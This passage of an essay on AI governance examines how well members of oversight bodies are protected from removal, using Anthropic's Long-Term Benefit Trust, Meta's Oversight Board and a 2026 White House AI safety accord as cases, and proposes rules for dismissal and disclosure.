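According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove directors for a majority of the authorized seats. Because this power covers a majority rather than a fixed number, enlarging the board should not dilute the trust's share of seats.

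The trustees have added Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and, in January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, which are very short for an oversight body. But they vote on appointments themselves, so a trustee who dissents is at more risk from colleagues than from management.

The trust's record in appointing directors is mixed. It has chosen Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. All have run large organizations, but none is known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

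Directors do not need to be AI researchers to stop a reckless release, and Narasimhan has experience seeking regulators' approval in the drug industry. But there is no public evidence that the trust's directors have outvoted management on a safety question.

Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (by the pseudonymous writer "loops," 2026) lists seven board seats: four for the trust, including the empty one; two for the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei; and one for the investor Yasmin Razavi. The vacancy left the trust's directors with three of six votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so management could win a 3–3 vote even though the trust had a majority of the authorized seats.

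The trust had the power to fill the seat but left it empty for more than four months, so this happened without anyone having to weaken the trust. A deadline for filling the seat could have prevented the delay. The trustees may have been looking for an unusually good candidate, and there is no sign that the board split along these lines while the seat was empty.

The most disputed part of the design is the power to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust as of 2023. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust alone. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the company gained experience with the trust and its technology became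 more powerful.

Loops found no such override in Anthropic's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. As of early October, Anthropic had not published that agreement or a voting agreement that might limit how the trust appoints directors. Outsiders could not judge how strong the trust was without knowing how many votes it took to change it, and loops urged Anthropic to publish both documents.

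The listing changes who holds those votes. Under Anthropic's filing, a single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a company controlled by the seven co-founders owns that share. Only one of the five classes of common stock is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Employees receive a separate class, Class E, which carries votes only on certain limited matters.

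This should protect the trust from new investors who care only about profit, since they could not overrule it without the founders. It protects the trust much less from management, because in Mowshowitz's reading the founders need only the employees' support. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the founders and a loyal staff could overrule the trust by vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave. The founders and employees also own stock, which might lose value if a model were delayed for long.

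Unlike a revolt, a formal vote has a known threshold and lets employees oppose their leaders without giving up their jobs. Many of Anthropic's staff care about safety and know more about its models than the trustees do. They might well side with the trust, but nothing in the design requires them to.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can instruct Meta to allow or remove content on Facebook and Instagram. It does not approve AI models, but its membership rules are unusually detailed.

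A trust separates the Oversight Board from Facebook. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) describes the original design, in which at least three individual trustees and a corporate trustee oversee the board's budget and payroll and formally appoint and remove members. The trust also owns the company that employs the board's staff, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. Axon's advisers and OpenAI's safety committee had no comparable arrangement.

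The Oversight Board's charter (2023) set staggered three-year terms and limited members to three. The trustees oversee renewals, so a member who rules against Meta does not depend on Meta for another term. The original charter let the trustees remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member had decided a case. Under the board's bylaws (2025), the trust agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with the charter or the bylaws, so nobody can weaken the trust by rewriting either document.

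Co-chairs of the Oversight Board may serve no more than six years, and this limit works in practice. The Board announced that two of its first co-chairs, Helle Thorning-Schmidt and Michael McConnell, had stepped down as co-chairs at the end of their terms.

The Oversight Board's funding has been less secure than its members' seats. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). But in 2026 it cut the board's funding significantly and told members that it might stop paying after 2028, according to sources cited in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. The staff were expecting another round of layoffs.

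In May 2026 the board announced that Meta had added enough money to keep it running through 2028. Carozza, the board's co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would go into the board's irrevocable trust. The sum was $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024.

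Meta cannot take that money back or use it to punish the board for a ruling. But members know that the board's survival after 2028 probably depends on Meta's goodwill, which gives them a reason to be careful with the company before then. Platformer describes one option, in which the trust would create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. This would reduce dependence on Meta if other companies were willing to fund a body that could rule against them.

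Meta may also have ordinary reasons to spend less on the board, and after funding it for years, the company is entitled to ask whether it is worth the money. The board's defenders can point to the more than 300 recommendations it made from 2020 to 2025, about three quarters of which Meta carried out, according to MediaPost.

### The case against entrenchment

Rules that protect an oversight body's good members also protect members who make bad decisions, which can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. The four members of Axon's board who supported a drone trial thought it might prevent police shootings. If they were right, giving the other eight a permanent veto would have done serious harm.

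Members can also come under the influence of someone other than management. A competitor might offer one of them a job, or a donor might fund another's research. A body whose members choose their own successors could pass from one generation of a political movement to the next, and nobody outside would have a vote. A body can also paralyze a company through quarrels or neglect, even if no member intends harm.

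Morley and colleagues make a version of this argument for the stockholders' power to change Anthropic's trust, which they call a modest experiment. Making an untested body impossible to change would be rash, because its designers cannot foresee how it will behave. Requiring a larger supermajority of stockholders as time passes is a reasonable response, since it keeps change easiest while the design is new. The objection is that the stockholders who can correct the trustees may profit from overruling them.

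An outside authority could hold the power to remove members instead. Delaware's Court of Chancery already has a narrow version of this power. It can remove a director who has a felony conviction connected with the job, or whom a court has found disloyal to the company, if further conditions are met. A judge has no stake in the next release and must give reasons. But a court is suited to judging misconduct, not whether a safety committee has become too cautious, and its procedure may take months.

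An attorney general or a federal agency could take a broader view but would also bring politics into the decision. A government that buys a company's models for its military, or wants to stay ahead of China, may dislike a cautious committee as much as management does. President Trump's dismissals at the federal privacy board show how quickly a president can remove critics when no court stops him. An outside body with the power to remove members is therefore safest if it can act only on a complaint and for listed reasons.

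A better reply is to separate the power to dismiss from the power to replace. The company's board could remove a member it couldn't work with, but someone else would choose the successor. If the committee opposes a release by 3–2 and the board removes one opponent, the vote is tied, and under a rule that makes releases wait by default, the release still waits. If the new member also opposes it, the vote is again 3–2 against. Management would have little reason to remove anyone merely for disagreeing, but could still remove someone who leaked secrets or never came to meetings.

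Under this rule, repeated dismissals could wear a committee down or frighten the next member. Limiting dismissals without cause to one a year would reduce that danger, as would publishing the reasons for each dismissal.

The company could also accept members who are firmly protected from removal but limit their power. For example, their veto might expire after 90 days unless an outside evaluator agreed that the model was dangerous. This deals well with paralysis but works badly against a slow or hidden danger, which may take more than 90 days to prove. Disputes over membership would also become disputes over the choice of evaluator.

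How strongly the rules should protect a body's members depends on whether wrongly delaying a model would be worse than wrongly releasing it. A delayed model can still come out later, though patients or customers may suffer in the meantime and a less careful competitor may get ahead. But nobody can fully recall a model whose files have leaked, or undo an attack it has carried out. Members who make decisions that risk such irreversible harm should be hard to remove, though it should be easy for others to question them. A body that only advises on ordinary products needs much less protection, because the company can already ignore its advice.

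### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. It commits each company to four layers of control: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to receive their reports (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

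None of the four layers deals with dismissal. The accord sets no term for the internal team's leader, requires no reason for replacing the auditor, and does not protect a director's seat on the new committee. It requires the committee to be independent, but in a Delaware company the full board would still normally choose and remove the committee's members. A company could keep every promise in the accord and still replace the people in all three oversight roles each year.

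The dates the White House announced in December do not fill this gap. The companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. But those standards cover technical controls on the models, not the jobs of the people who check them. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

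The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it leaves open the possibility that its measures might one day become law, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. He did not name any members. If he could dismiss them at will, he could empty the board as easily as the Homeland Security department's board was emptied in January 2025.

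The missing rule could be modeled on one from financial auditing. A listed US company that dismisses its auditor must tell the public within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's version. The company can still hire a more agreeable auditor, but investors learn about the change soon after it happens. The six companies could adopt the same practice for their safety auditors and the heads of their internal teams without waiting for a law.
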